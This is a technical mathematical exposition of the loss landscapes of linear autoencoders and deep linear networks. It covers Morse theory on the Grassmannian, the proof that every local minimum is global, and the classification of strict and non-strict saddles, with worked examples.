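Let m = 4 and k = 2, and suppose the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Grassmannian has dimension 4, and D has six critical points on it. The eigenvalues sum to 15, so D at each critical point is 15 minus the sum of the two kept eigenvalues.

| Kept directions | D | Rotations that lower D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 3 to 2 | 1 |
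| 1, 4 | 6 | 4 to 2, 4 to 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 9 | 2 to 1, 3 to 1 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 10 | 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 4 to 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4 | 12 | 3 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 1, 4 to 2 | 4 |

For every m and k, only one plane has index 0. Each i_j is at least j, so the sum in the formula is zero only if i_j = j for every j, which means that the plane keeps the top k directions.

In the table, the index never falls as D rises. In a related conference paper, Baldi wrote that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because they offer fewer directions of escape. This is only a tendency. With eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the plane that keeps directions 1 and 5 has a lower loss than the plane that keeps directions 2 and 3, but a higher index (3 instead of 2).

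We can compare the six indices with the topology of the Grassmannian. The d-th Betti number of a space is the number of independent d-dimensional holes, or of connected components when d = 0. Betti numbers modulo 2 come from a version of the theory that tracks only whether a count is odd or even. By the Morse inequalities, a Morse function on a compact space without boundary has at least as many critical points of index d as the d-th Betti number.

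For this Grassmannian, the Betti numbers modulo 2 are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 for d = 0 to 4. They equal the numbers of critical points for each d, so D has the fewest critical points that any Morse function on this space can have. A Morse function with this property is called perfect modulo 2. The ordinary Betti numbers are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which would give a lower bound of only two critical points.

Kunin and colleagues explain the match with Morse homology, which recovers the Betti numbers by counting the downhill gradient paths between critical points whose indices differ by one. For D, these paths rotate one principal direction into another and come in pairs, one for each sense of rotation. For instance, the plane spanned by u_1 and u_3 can descend to the plane spanned by u_1 and u_2 by turning u_3 towards u_2 or towards −u_2. The paths are counted modulo 2, so each pair contributes zero.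 No critical points cancel, and the number of critical points of each index therefore equals the corresponding Betti number.

In *Integrable Gradient Flows and Morse Theory*, Dynnikov and Veselov proved perfection modulo 2 for a class of functions that includes D, up to sign, scale and an added constant. Their proof predates the work of Kunin and colleagues, who suggested that they might be the first to construct such a function directly on the real Grassmannian.

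### What changes on returning to the weights

Training adjusts weight matrices instead of planes, and each critical plane corresponds to a family of weights. If U_I is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions, the family consists of all pairs W_2 = U_I C and W_1 = C⁻¹U_Iᵀ, where C is any invertible k × k matrix. An unpenalized autoencoder can therefore learn the best plane but not the individual principal directions. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end at a rather random-looking C and suggested that this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with principal component analysis.

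Critical points of lower rank also appear, since the network may use only ℓ < k of the available dimensions. By a theorem of Kunin and colleagues, their index is

(i_1 − 1) + ... + (i_ℓ − ℓ) + (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ).

The last term arises because each unused hidden dimension can start to represent any of the m − ℓ omitted directions, and each such pairing gives one direction in weight space along which the loss decreases. In the example, the network has 16 weights and its critical points form eleven families.

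| Rank of Z | Families | Twice the loss | Index | Dimension of each family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 7, 11, 13, 14 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Kunin and colleagues give kℓ as the dimension of a family of critical points of rank ℓ, which would be 2 for rank 1 when k = 2. This is too small when ℓ lies strictly between 0 and k, because they allow only one output matrix for each input matrix. At a critical point of rank ℓ, W_1 = GU_Iᵀ and W_2 = U_IH, where G is a k × ℓ matrix and H can be any matrix with HG equal to the identity. The family therefore has dimension ℓ(2k − ℓ).

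The loss in the weights is not a Morse function, but it is Morse–Bott, since the curvature is zero only along the families of critical points. The contributions of the critical points also add up to 1, the Euler characteristic of the weight space. Each rank-1 family can shrink to a circle and each rank-2 family to two circles, so these families contribute zero, while the all-zero point has even index and contributes 1. Weight decay shrinks the families, but continuous ones remain when k is at least 2, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the loss nor the penalty.

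The lower bound of six critical points applies only to functions on the space of planes, not to functions of the weights. The space of all weights can shrink to a point, so its topology does not require any saddles.

### How much the Morse argument proves

Linear algebra gives both the critical planes and their indices, and the index formula shows that there is only one minimum. The Morse inequalities could not show this, because they guarantee at least one minimum but allow more. Another loss on the same planes could satisfy them and still have a spurious minimum.

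But the reflection that Dynnikov and Veselov use to prove perfection gives a Morse-theoretic proof that doesn't need the index formula. For a critical plane S_I, the reflection flips the sign of every principal direction that S_I omits. It leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so it preserves the values of D, and it maps every critical plane to itself. Near S_I, it reverses the sign of every coordinate a_ri.

Suppose that S_I has index 1. Passing its level attaches a 1-handle to the region below, and the reflection swaps the two ends of the handle. Each component of the region below contains a local minimum, because the region is compact. The reflection fixes this minimum and so maps the component to itself. Both ends therefore lie on the same component, and the handle makes a loop instead of merging two components.

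Only critical points of index 1 can merge components, so no components merge. Each local minimum starts a new component, but the whole Grassmannian is connected, so there is exactly one local minimum.

This proof still relies on linear algebra for the list of critical planes and their nondegeneracy. The proof by tilting the plane is shorter, and it also works when singular values coincide and D is no longer a Morse function. Both proofs need a separate argument for the lower-rank points in weight space. Lejay and colleagues also work with projections, but they use explicit paths instead of Morse theory to rule out spurious minima at any depth.

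Morse theory is more useful for describing how the regions below a level fit together. In the example, the global minima in weight space form two separate pieces, one where C has positive determinant and one where it has negative determinant. The path

W_2 = [u_1, cos(t)u_2 + sin(t)u_3],  W_1 = W_2ᵀ

leads from one piece to the other as t goes from 0 to π. Its highest point is the saddle that keeps directions 1 and 3, where twice the loss is 5.

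No path between the pieces can stay below that level. Below it, the network must have rank 2, because twice the loss is at least 7 at lower rank. The region of planes below the saddle contains only one critical point, the minimum, so by Morse theory it is a deformed four-dimensional ball. One can orient all the planes in a ball consistently, so the columns of W_2 cannot switch orientation along a path that stays below the saddle. The two pieces therefore join exactly at the index-1 saddle. If k = m, there are no omitted directions to rotate into, and the pieces meet only where the rank drops, as they do at the origin of the two-weight network.

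## Any depth with squared loss: the proof that every local minimum is global

In 1989, Baldi and Hornik found every critical point for networks with one hidden layer. In the same paper they conjectured, without proof, that in deeper linear networks the loss is convex in each layer when the others are fixed, and that it has no spurious minima. Baldi and Lu proved the first part, which is easier, in 2012. Kawaguchi proved the second in 2016, for any depth and any layer widths, in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*.

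Kawaguchi assumed that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the eigenvalues of Σ = Z⋆XXᵀZ⋆ᵀ are all different. Under these conditions every local minimum of G is global, and every other critical point is a saddle.

Kawaguchi's proof uses the Hessian. At a local minimum the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. With two layers, any point that meets both conditions is a global minimum. With three or more layers, non-strict saddles such as the origin of the three-weight network also meet them. Kawaguchi therefore adjusts the weights at a candidate point, one layer after another, by arbitrarily small amounts that don't change the loss, until the partial products have a high enough rank. The second derivatives at the new point are then enough to determine whether it is a global minimum.

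Simpler proofs followed. In *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) first showed that F has no spurious minima among matrices of rank at most d, where d is the smallest layer width, counting the input and output, and therefore the highest rank Z can have. They then showed that writing such a matrix as a product of layers doesn't add any spurious minima. Their proof needs X and Y to have linearly independent rows, but it allows repeated eigenvalues and any number of outputs. Zhang (2020), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, removed the remaining conditions, so the theorem holds for any data.

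### When a zero gradient is enough

Part of the theorem follows at once from the gradient formula. At a critical point, every layer k satisfies

(W_p···W_{k+1})ᵀ ∇F(Z) (W_{k−1}···W_1)ᵀ = 0.

If for some k the product of the later layers has rank d_p and the product of the earlier layers has rank d_0, we can cancel both factors, which leaves ∇F(Z) = 0. Then Z = Z⋆, so the weights are a global minimum. For k = 1 there are no earlier layers, so it is enough that W_p···W_2 has rank d_p.

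Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017) quantify this in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*. If there are no more outputs than inputs and σ is the smallest singular value of W_p···W_2, then the norm of the gradient with respect to W_1 is at least σ times the norm of ∇F(Z). A nearly zero gradient therefore means a nearly optimal network, unless σ is close to zero.

Yun and colleagues turned the observation into a test. Assume that the network has no bottleneck and that YXᵀ has full rank. If Z has the full rank min(d_0, d_p) at a critical point, then either W_p···W_2 has rank d_p or W_{p−1}···W_1 has rank d_0, because a product never has higher rank than any of its factors. Either way, the point is a global minimum. If Z has lower rank, it can't equal Z⋆, which has full rank, so the point is a saddle. Kawaguchi's theorem doesn't determine which of the two a given critical point is,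 but here the rank of Z does. Yun and colleagues point out that no efficient test of this kind exists for non-convex problems in general.

Without the condition on YXᵀ, the test would misclassify the all-zero network as a saddle when all the targets are zero, even though the network is then a global minimum of rank 0.

The easy case always applies when all layers are square and have the form I + V_k, as in a network with skip connections, and all singular values of every V_k are below 1. Every layer is then invertible, so Z has full rank and every critical point in this region is a global minimum. Hardt and Ma had proved this for a linear target with positive determinant plus Gaussian noise. Yun and colleagues derive it from their rank test without requiring a positive determinant.

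The remaining critical points are those where Z has lower rank than the widths allow, and those of networks with a bottleneck, where ∇F(Z) can be nonzero even at the best weights.

### From layers to a projection

In November 2026 Lejay and colleagues gave a proof that covers both kinds without using the Hessian. They assume only that XXᵀ is invertible. They describe their assumptions as simpler than those in the existing literature, but this overlooks Zhang's theorem, which has no assumptions.

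The assumption loses little generality. If the inputs span only a subspace of the input space, the loss depends on W_1 only through its action on that subspace, so we can treat the subspace as the whole input space. The smaller network satisfies the assumption, and any local minimum of the original network gives a local minimum of the smaller one with the same loss.

The first step removes the layers from the problem. At a critical point, the gradient with respect to W_1 gives (W_p···W_2)ᵀ∇F(Z) = 0. Multiplying on the left by W_1ᵀ completes the product to Zᵀ. In the same way, the gradient with respect to W_p, multiplied on the right by W_pᵀ, gives a second equation:

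Zᵀ∇F(Z) = 0  and  ∇F(Z)Zᵀ = 0.

If Z has rank r, these are exactly the conditions for Z to be a critical point of F among the matrices of rank r. To see this, take any square matrices K and H and move from Z to (I + tK)Z(I + tH), which still has rank r when t is small. To first order in t, F changes by t times

⟨∇F(Z), KZ + ZH⟩ = ⟨∇F(Z)Zᵀ, K⟩ + ⟨Zᵀ∇F(Z), H⟩.

This is zero for every K and H only if both equations hold.

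Conversely, each such matrix Z comes from some critical weights. We factor Z as UV, where U has r columns and V has r rows. We put V in the top r rows of W_1, U in the left r columns of W_p and an r × r identity matrix in the top left corner of every layer between them, and fill the rest with zeros. All p gradients then vanish. A network of any depth therefore has the same critical end-to-end matrices as a two-layer network whose hidden layer has width d.

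Next comes the form of Z. Since ∇F(Z) = (Z − Z⋆)XXᵀ and XXᵀ is invertible, the first equation becomes Zᵀ(Z − Z⋆) = 0. Every column of Z − Z⋆ is therefore perpendicular to the column space of Z. If P is the orthogonal projection onto that column space, then P(Z − Z⋆) = 0 and PZ = Z, so

Z = PZ⋆.

Lejay and colleagues call the set of all matrices of this form the critical thalweg, after the geographical term for the line that joins the lowest points along a valley floor. Here each valley consists of the matrices whose columns lie in one fixed subspace of the output space. On each valley, F is convex and has a single minimizer, PZ⋆, and the thalweg is the set of these minimizers for all subspaces. A matrix Z lies on the thalweg exactly when inserting an extra linear layer between the data and the network could not lower the loss.

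We can draw the thalweg when there is one input and two outputs. Z is then a point in the plane, and F is the squared distance from Z to Z⋆, up to a constant and a positive factor. The one-dimensional subspaces are the lines through the origin, and F is lowest on each line at the foot of the perpendicular from Z⋆. By Thales' theorem, these feet form a circle whose diameter is the segment from 0 to Z⋆. The loss decreases all the way from 0 to Z⋆ along either half of the circle.

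On the thalweg the loss depends only on P. Substituting Z = PZ⋆ gives

F(PZ⋆) = ½‖Y‖² − ½Tr(ΣP),

the formula that Baldi and Hornik's analysis gives for two layers. The second gradient equation becomes (I − P)ΣP = 0, which means, as in the two-layer case, that P and Σ commute.

The trace alone gives the same condition. If the subspace rotates at a rate given by an antisymmetric matrix K, then Tr(ΣP) changes at the rate Tr(K(PΣ − ΣP)), which is zero for every K only if PΣ = ΣP. The critical points of the loss are therefore the same as the critical positions of the subspace.

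A projection P that commutes with Σ keeps some number of dimensions from each eigenspace of Σ. If the eigenvalues are all different, P keeps some eigenvectors and drops the others. If an eigenvalue repeats, P can keep any subspace of that dimension from its eigenspace. This can give a continuous family of critical projections, but they all have the same loss, so the proof doesn't need to assume distinct eigenvalues.

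### Four critical values

Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, X is the identity matrix, and Y is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1). Then Z⋆ = Y, Σ = diag(4, 1) and ‖Y‖² = 5. The projection can keep neither direction, one or both, and the loss is 2.5 minus half the sum of the kept eigenvalues.

| Directions learned | Z | Loss | Every hidden layer has at least two units | Narrowest hidden layer has one unit |
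|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.5 | saddle | saddle |
| the weaker (eigenvalue 1) | diag(0, 1) | 2 | saddle | saddle |
| the stronger (eigenvalue 4) | diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | saddle | global minimum |
| both | diag(2, 1) | 0 | global minimum | out of reach |

Here, a network has learned a direction if its predictions match the best linear predictions along that direction. Its output is zero along the directions it has not learned. At loss 2, the network fits the second output exactly and predicts zero for the first, although the first accounts for four fifths of ‖Y‖².

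For general data, the loss at a critical point exceeds F(Z⋆) by half the sum of the eigenvalues left out. Wendin and Altafini count 2^(d_p) critical values when there is no bottleneck and different sets of eigenvalues have different sums. If two sets have the same sum, their critical values coincide. With eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, for example, a network that has learned only the first direction has the same loss as one that has learned only the other two.

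The list of values doesn't depend on depth, but the set of weights behind each value does. In the example, consider three layers with

W_1 = diag(2, a),  W_2 = diag(1, b),  W_3 = diag(1, c).

The first output is already correct, and the remaining loss is ½(1 − abc)², the loss of the three-weight network. The critical points of this form at loss 0.5 are therefore the three coordinate axes, where at least two of a, b and c are zero. Wendin and Altafini describe the general pattern, from work by Achour and colleagues. After a change of basis in the hidden layers, r coordinates carry the learned directions through the network. Each layer can also contain a leftover block that has no effect on Z, and the point is critical if at least two of these blocks are zero.

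Lejay and colleagues also place all critical points on a single curve in the plane. Let ρ = ‖ZX‖/‖Y‖ be the relative size of the predictions and θ the angle between the predictions and the targets, both regarded as long vectors. The loss is then

½‖Y‖²(1 − 2ρ cos θ + ρ²).

For a given acute angle, the best size is ρ = cos θ, and every point of the thalweg satisfies this equation. The number ρ² is the share of ‖Y‖² that the network accounts for, which statisticians call the uncentred coefficient of determination. At the four critical values, ρ² is 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

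### Two ways down

We still need to show how to lower the loss from every critical projection that isn't optimal. There are two ways to do this, depending on whether Z already has the highest rank the network allows.

If P keeps an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ_v and omits an eigenvector u with a larger eigenvalue λ_u, rotate v towards u. At angle θ the kept direction is cos(θ)v + sin(θ)u, and its contribution to Tr(ΣP) is

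cos²(θ)λ_v + sin²(θ)λ_u = λ_v + sin²(θ)(λ_u − λ_v).

The loss therefore decreases throughout the rotation from 0 to 90 degrees, and at angle θ it has fallen by ½ sin²(θ)(λ_u − λ_v). In the example, the rotation starts at diag(0, 1) and ends at diag(2, 0), and the loss falls from 2 to 0.5. At 45 degrees, the loss is 1.25 and both rows of Z are (1, 0.5). Baldi and Hornik's tilt is the beginning of this path, which ends at another critical point. Repeated rotations lead to the projection onto the top r eigenvectors.

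If the rank of P is below d, the network can also learn an additional direction without giving up an old one. Choose an omitted unit eigenvector v with eigenvalue μ > 0 and follow

Z(t) = (P + t²vvᵀ)Z⋆

from t = 0 to t = 1. The loss falls by (t² − t⁴/2)μ, which increases throughout this range and ends at μ/2. Lejay and colleagues use the projection formula here, and it gives a drop of ½t²μ. But P + t²vvᵀ is a projection only at the two ends, so their expression is wrong in between. The slip is harmless, since the correct expression has the same end values and also rises steadily. If every omitted eigenvalue is zero, no such v exists, but then PZ⋆ = Z⋆ and the network is already at the minimum of F.

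In the example, this move takes diag(0, 1) to diag(2t², 1) and lowers the loss from 2 directly to 0. So when every hidden layer has at least two units, either route leads out of the second row of the table.

To call all these points saddles, one must also exclude local maxima. If Z is not zero, multiply one layer by a number s. The loss is a strictly convex quadratic function of s, so s = 1 can't be a local maximum. If Z = 0, small changes to the weights can produce a nonzero product M, and flipping the sign of one of these changes produces −M. Since

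F(M) + F(−M) = 2F(0) + ‖MX‖²,

at least one of the two has a higher loss than Z = 0.

### Does the path start at the given weights?

So far the paths run through end-to-end matrices, but training changes the weights, and many weight settings have the same product Z. To show that a particular setting is not a local minimum, we need points with lower loss near it, not just near some other factorization of Z.

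Lejay and colleagues skip this step. They argue that if no descending path led from the given weights to a global minimum, none would lead from Z to the best end-to-end matrix. This assumes that every path of products comes from a continuous path of weights starting at the given weights.

Nouiehed and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Learning Deep Models*, call this property local openness. A map is locally open at a point if every value near the point's image is the image of a nearby point. Here the map is matrix multiplication, and the values are matrices of rank at most d. Where multiplication is locally open, a local minimum in the weights gives a local minimum of F among those matrices. The argument works at those points, but multiplication isn't locally open everywhere.

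A two-layer example shows how it can fail. Let E_ij be the 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere. Let X be the identity matrix, Y = E_12, W_1 = E_11 and W_2 = E_22. The product W_2W_1 and both gradients are zero, so this is a critical point with loss ½. Σ has one nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the first output direction, and the rank-increasing path is Z(t) = t²E_12.

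No weights near the given ones produce εE_12 for any nonzero ε. The second row of εE_12 is zero, and the second row of W_2 is close to (0, 1), so a nonzero combination of the rows of W_1 must vanish. W_1 therefore has rank at most 1, and because it is close to E_11 it is nonzero, so its rank is exactly 1 and its rows are all multiples of a vector close to (1, 0). The rows of the product are combinations of the rows of W_1, so they are multiples of the same vector. But the first row of εE_12 is (0, ε), which is not a multiple of that vector, so the weights cannot follow the path continuously.

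The theorem survives, because there are other ways down. Add εE_22 to W_1 and εE_12 to W_2. The product becomes εE_22 + ε²E_12, and the loss is

½(1 − ε² + ε⁴),

which is below ½ for small nonzero ε. The product temporarily acquires an unwanted entry of size ε, but the error this adds is smaller than the gain.

Zhang's proof fixes this systematically by first changing the weights without changing the product. In the example, W_2 maps the first hidden coordinate to zero, so W_1 can send anything into it. Replacing W_1 by E_11 + δE_12 keeps the product at zero but changes the gradient with respect to W_2 from zero to −δE_11. Adding sE_11 to W_2 then gives a loss of ½(s² + (1 − sδ)²), which for δ > 0 falls as s increases from zero. The original point is therefore not a local minimum. If it were, the shifted point, which has the same loss, would also be a local minimum for small δ, and its gradient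 would be zero.

For deeper networks, Zhang splits the layers at the narrowest one, j, into A = W_p···W_{j+1} and B = W_j···W_1. If A has rank below d, then for every layer i up to j there is a nonzero vector w_i that the later layers map to zero. Adding w_i v_iᵀ to each of these layers, for any small vectors v_i, leaves Z unchanged but changes B. At a local minimum, ∇F(Z)Bᵀ must be zero, which Zhang derives from a theorem of Laurent and von Brecht on networks without a bottleneck. Unless ∇F(Z) = 0, Zhang can choose the v_i so that this condition fails for the new B. A transposed argument applies if B has rank below d. Both A and B must therefore have rank d at any spurious minimum.

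In that last case the rotation does start at the given weights. If there is no bottleneck, Z then has full rank and the easy case applies. If there is a bottleneck, we rotate the output of W_p, which rotates the column space of A, and adjust W_1 so that B remains the best fit for the rotated A. This adjustment is possible because W_j···W_2 has rank d, so small changes to W_1 can produce any small change to B. The product equals P(θ)Z⋆ throughout the rotation, and the layers between the first and the last stay fixed.

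Lu and Kawaguchi use a different fix. With all layers but one held fixed, the loss is a least-squares problem in the remaining layer, and its minimizers form a flat space. If Y has independent rows, this space contains a full-rank matrix, and a tiny step towards it raises the layer's rank without changing the loss. After enough such steps, Z has rank d, and small changes to the weights can then produce every nearby matrix of rank at most d. Their theorem doesn't cover the example above, because its Y has a row of zeros.

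Low-rank targets have caused mistakes elsewhere. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn present a three-layer network as a counterexample to the theorem for such targets. It has hidden layers of one unit each, X is the identity and Y = E_22. The weights are W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = 0 and W_3 = (1, 0)ᵀ, with loss ½, and they state that this point is a spurious minimum. But changing the weights to (1, t), t² and (1, t)ᵀ gives a loss of

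½(1 − t⁴ + 2t⁶ + t⁸),

which is below ½ for small t. The point is a saddle, in agreement with Zhang's theorem. The loss falls only at fourth order along this path, which makes the descent easy to miss.

Lejay and colleagues claim that a descending path leads from each saddle to a global minimum, which is slightly stronger than the absence of spurious minima. When the data have full rank and no hidden layer is narrower than the output, a different argument gives such a path from the given weights. A saddle that isn't a local minimum has points with lower loss arbitrarily close to it, and because G is a polynomial, a smooth curve leads down to some of them. From one of these points we can follow gradient flow, which stays bounded and converges to a single critical point, by a result in Wendin and Altafini's survey. That critical point has a lower loss than the saddle. If it is another saddle,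 we repeat the procedure. G has only finitely many critical values, so the descent ends at a global minimum after finitely many rounds.

### What a bottleneck changes

A bottleneck shortens the list of critical values. If the narrowest hidden layer has width d, P can keep at most d directions. With four outputs, distinct positive eigenvalues and d = 2, P can keep none, one or two directions, which gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 choices instead of 16. These are the eleven families of the two-layer autoencoder with two hidden units.

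If the rank of Z⋆ exceeds d, the global minimum is PZ⋆, where P projects onto the span of d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. When X is the identity, this is the Eckart–Young theorem on the best low-rank approximation of a matrix. If the d-th and (d + 1)-th eigenvalues are equal, P is not unique, and many end-to-end matrices attain the minimum.

The easy case then doesn't help. In the example with one hidden unit, the global minimum is diag(2, 0), where ∇F(Z) = diag(0, −1). Increasing the second diagonal entry would lower the loss, but it would give Z rank 2, and one hidden unit allows at most rank 1.

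Convexity doesn't help either, because the matrices of rank at most d do not form a convex set. For example, diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 1) have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. The network therefore cannot follow the straight line between them, the natural path in a convex problem. The rotation connects the same two matrices through matrices of rank 1, and the loss falls along the way. Once Z has rank d, the rotation is the only one of the two moves still available.

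For the same reason, the rank test needs a second condition. With one hidden unit, diag(0, 1) and diag(2, 0) both have the highest possible rank, but only the second is optimal. In the test of Yun and colleagues, a critical point is a global minimum exactly when Z has rank d and the column space of W_p···W_{j+1}, the product of the layers after the narrowest one, equals the span of the top d eigenvectors of Σ. Their result assumes full-rank data and distinct singular values of Z⋆X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ.

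*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) studies the curvature of the loss around the minima of networks without a bottleneck. It considers only global minima because Laurent and von Brecht's theorem rules out spurious minima for these networks. It adds that, with squared loss, networks with a bottleneck have no spurious minima either.

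## Three or more layers: saddle points that the Hessian cannot detect

In a two-layer network, every saddle has a direction in which the loss falls at second order. Deeper networks do not have this property. The origin of the three-weight network, for example, is a saddle where all second derivatives are zero. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2022) identifies exactly which saddles have no negative Hessian eigenvalue.

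### Flat directions from a change of basis

Recall that a change of basis in hidden layer k, from W_k to PW_k and from W_{k+1} to W_{k+1}P⁻¹ with P invertible, keeps Z fixed and critical points critical. If P = I + tK for some square matrix K, then varying t gives a curve of critical points. At t = 0 it sets off in the direction

V_k = KW_k,  V_{k+1} = −W_{k+1}K,

with the other layers unchanged. The gradient is zero all along the curve, so its rate of change at t = 0 is also zero. But this rate of change is the Hessian applied to the direction. Unless the direction itself is zero, it is therefore an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero, or a flat direction for short.

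Taking K = I gives the rescaling of neighbouring layers used earlier to show that every critical point except the origin is degenerate. That argument does not cover the origin, but with three or more layers the product of the weights has no first-order or second-order terms there, so the Hessian is zero. Every critical point of such a network is therefore degenerate.

With two layers, the origin is nondegenerate whenever YXᵀ is square and invertible, as in the two-weight network. Wendin and Altafini state that the Hessian is always singular, but they only exhibit directions in which the curvature is zero. This does not prove that the Hessian is singular, because x² − y² also has zero curvature along the line x = y, and its Hessian is invertible.

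We can count the flat directions in a small case where X = I and Y = diag(2, 1), so the eigenvalues of Σ are 4 and 1. The network has one hidden layer with two units, which gives it eight weights.

- At the global minimum W_1 = diag(2, 1), W_2 = I, the four entries of K give four independent flat directions. There are no others, because the curvature is ‖V_2W_1 + V_1‖², which is zero only if V_1 = −V_2W_1.
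- At the saddle W_1 = diag(2, 0), W_2 = diag(1, 0), the lower right entry of K has no effect, which leaves three flat directions. The Hessian has one negative and four positive eigenvalues.
- At the origin there are no flat directions. Four eigenvalues are negative and four are positive.

In each case the number of flat directions equals the dimension of the family of critical points, which is the Morse–Bott property seen earlier in the linear autoencoder. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) proved this for one hidden layer and almost all data in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*. With more layers, there can be extra flat directions that do not come from a change of basis.

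### The two parts of the Hessian

Even a small network has a large Hessian. Three layers of 2 × 2 matrices already give a 12 × 12 matrix of second derivatives. Achour and colleagues and Chitour and colleagues therefore work with the quadratic form, which gives the curvature in each direction (V_1,...,V_p):

‖R_1X‖² + 2⟨∇F(Z), R_2⟩.

Here R_1 and R_2 are, as before, the first-order and second-order changes in Z, so only the second part can be negative.

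With two layers, R_2 is simply V_2V_1. No old weights remain in it, so one can always choose V_1 and V_2 to make ⟨∇F(Z), R_2⟩ negative when ∇F(Z) is not zero. With three layers,

R_2 = V_3V_2W_1 + V_3W_2V_1 + W_3V_2V_1,

and each term still contains one of the old matrices. If that matrix is zero, or if it has no room for the directions that the network has not yet learned, the term cannot help.

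To see this away from the origin, keep the same data and take W_1 = diag(2, 0) and W_2 = W_3 = diag(1, 0). The network has learned the stronger direction only, so Z = diag(2, 0), the loss is 0.5 and ∇F(Z) = diag(0, −1). Only the lower right entry of R_2 matters. Let g be the lower left entry of V_3 and h the upper right entry of V_1. The lower right entry of R_2 is then gh, and the curvature is

s² + 4g² + h² − 2gh = s² + 3g² + (g − h)²,

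where s is a combination of the three upper left entries. The second part of the form, −2gh, can be negative, but the first part always outweighs it. The Hessian therefore has three positive eigenvalues, nine zero ones and no negative ones.

Six of the nine flat directions come from changes of basis. The other three change the lower right entries of the weight matrices. As a function of these entries, the loss is the three-weight loss near its origin, where it falls only at third order.

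### The tightened condition

Achour and colleagues classify the critical points under Kawaguchi's conditions on the data, which include full rank and distinct eigenvalues of Σ. The hidden layers can have any widths. As before, d is the smallest layer width, and each critical point selects a set of r eigenvectors of Σ, where r is the rank of Z.

- If r = d and the set consists of the top d eigenvectors, the point is a global minimum.
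- If the set is not the top r eigenvectors, the point is a strict saddle.
- If the set is the top r and r is below d, the point is a non-strict saddle when it is "tightened" and a strict saddle otherwise.

To define the condition, imagine the matrices W_p,...,W_1 in a circle, with XYᵀ between W_1 and W_p. Removing two layers i > j cuts the circle into two products of consecutive matrices:

W_{i−1}···W_{j+1}  and  W_{j−1}···W_1 XYᵀ W_p···W_{i+1}.

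If i and j are neighbours, the first product is the identity matrix of the hidden layer between them. At a critical point, both products have rank at least r. The pair (i, j) is tightened if at least one of the two products has rank exactly r, and the critical point is tightened if every pair is.

These products come from the second part of the Hessian. Let A be the product of the layers after i, B the product of those between i and j, and C the product of those before j. The term for this pair is ⟨∇F(Z), AV_iBV_jC⟩, which depends on the current weights only through B and C∇F(Z)ᵀA. The rank of B exceeds r if the layers between i and j have more capacity than the learned directions use. The rank of CXYᵀA exceeds r exactly when C∇F(Z)ᵀA is nonzero, that is, when some of the remaining error is left after multiplication by A and C. If both ranks exceed r, changing only layers i and j is enough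 to start learning a new direction.

To prove the strict case, Achour and colleagues take a pair that is not tightened and change only W_i and W_j, with an adjustable factor β in the change. The curvature is then aβ² + cβ, with a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0, which is negative when β is small and has the opposite sign to c.

For the non-strict case, they first change the basis in the hidden layers to separate the learned directions from the leftover blocks. This doesn't affect the signs of the curvature, because every path in the old coordinates has a counterpart with the same loss in the new ones. They then show that at a tightened point the form is a sum of squares,

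a_1 + ‖A_2‖² + ‖A_3 − A_4‖²,

with a_1 ≥ 0. The expression s² + 3g² + (g − h)² above is an instance of it.

If the set is not the top r eigenvectors, Baldi and Hornik's tilt works at any depth. Wendin and Altafini give the corresponding direction in weight space, along which the curvature is again the smaller eigenvalue minus the larger.

A two-layer network has only the pair (2, 1), whose two products are the identity of size d_1 and XYᵀ. Both have rank at least d, so no critical point with r below d is tightened. This recovers the result that all saddles of a two-layer network are strict, at least for data that meet the conditions.

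### Three layers with eigenvalues 4 and 1

In the three-layer example, all matrices are 2 × 2 and XYᵀ = diag(2, 1) is invertible. The condition then reduces to a statement about single layers:

| Pair | Ranks of the two products | Tightened when r < 2 if |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and rank W_3 | W_3 has rank r |
| (3, 2) | 2 and rank W_1 | W_1 has rank r |
| (3, 1) | rank W_2 and 2 | W_2 has rank r |

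A critical point with r below 2 is therefore tightened exactly when all three weight matrices have the same rank as Z. Substituting sample points into the quadratic form gives the number of eigenvalues of each sign.

| W_1, W_2, W_3 | Loss | Negative | Zero | Positive | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1), I, I | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | global minimum |
| diag(2, 0), diag(1, 0), diag(1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 3 | non-strict saddle |
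| diag(2, 1), diag(1, 0), diag(1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 4 | strict saddle |
| diag(0, 1), diag(0, 1), diag(0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | strict saddle |
| I, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | strict saddle |
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 | non-strict saddle |

The two saddles at loss 0.5 compute the same linear map. They differ only in W_1, which has spare capacity at the second saddle. Changing W_2 and W_3 alone can use this capacity and lower the loss at second order.

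Earlier tests do not identify this saddle as strict. Kawaguchi showed that a saddle is strict if W_{p−1}···W_2 has rank d, and Chitour and colleagues weakened this condition, under further assumptions, to a rank above r. Both tests consider only the pair (p, 1). Neither applies here because W_2 has rank 1, the same as Z. However, the pair (3, 2) is not tightened, because W_1XYᵀ has rank 2.

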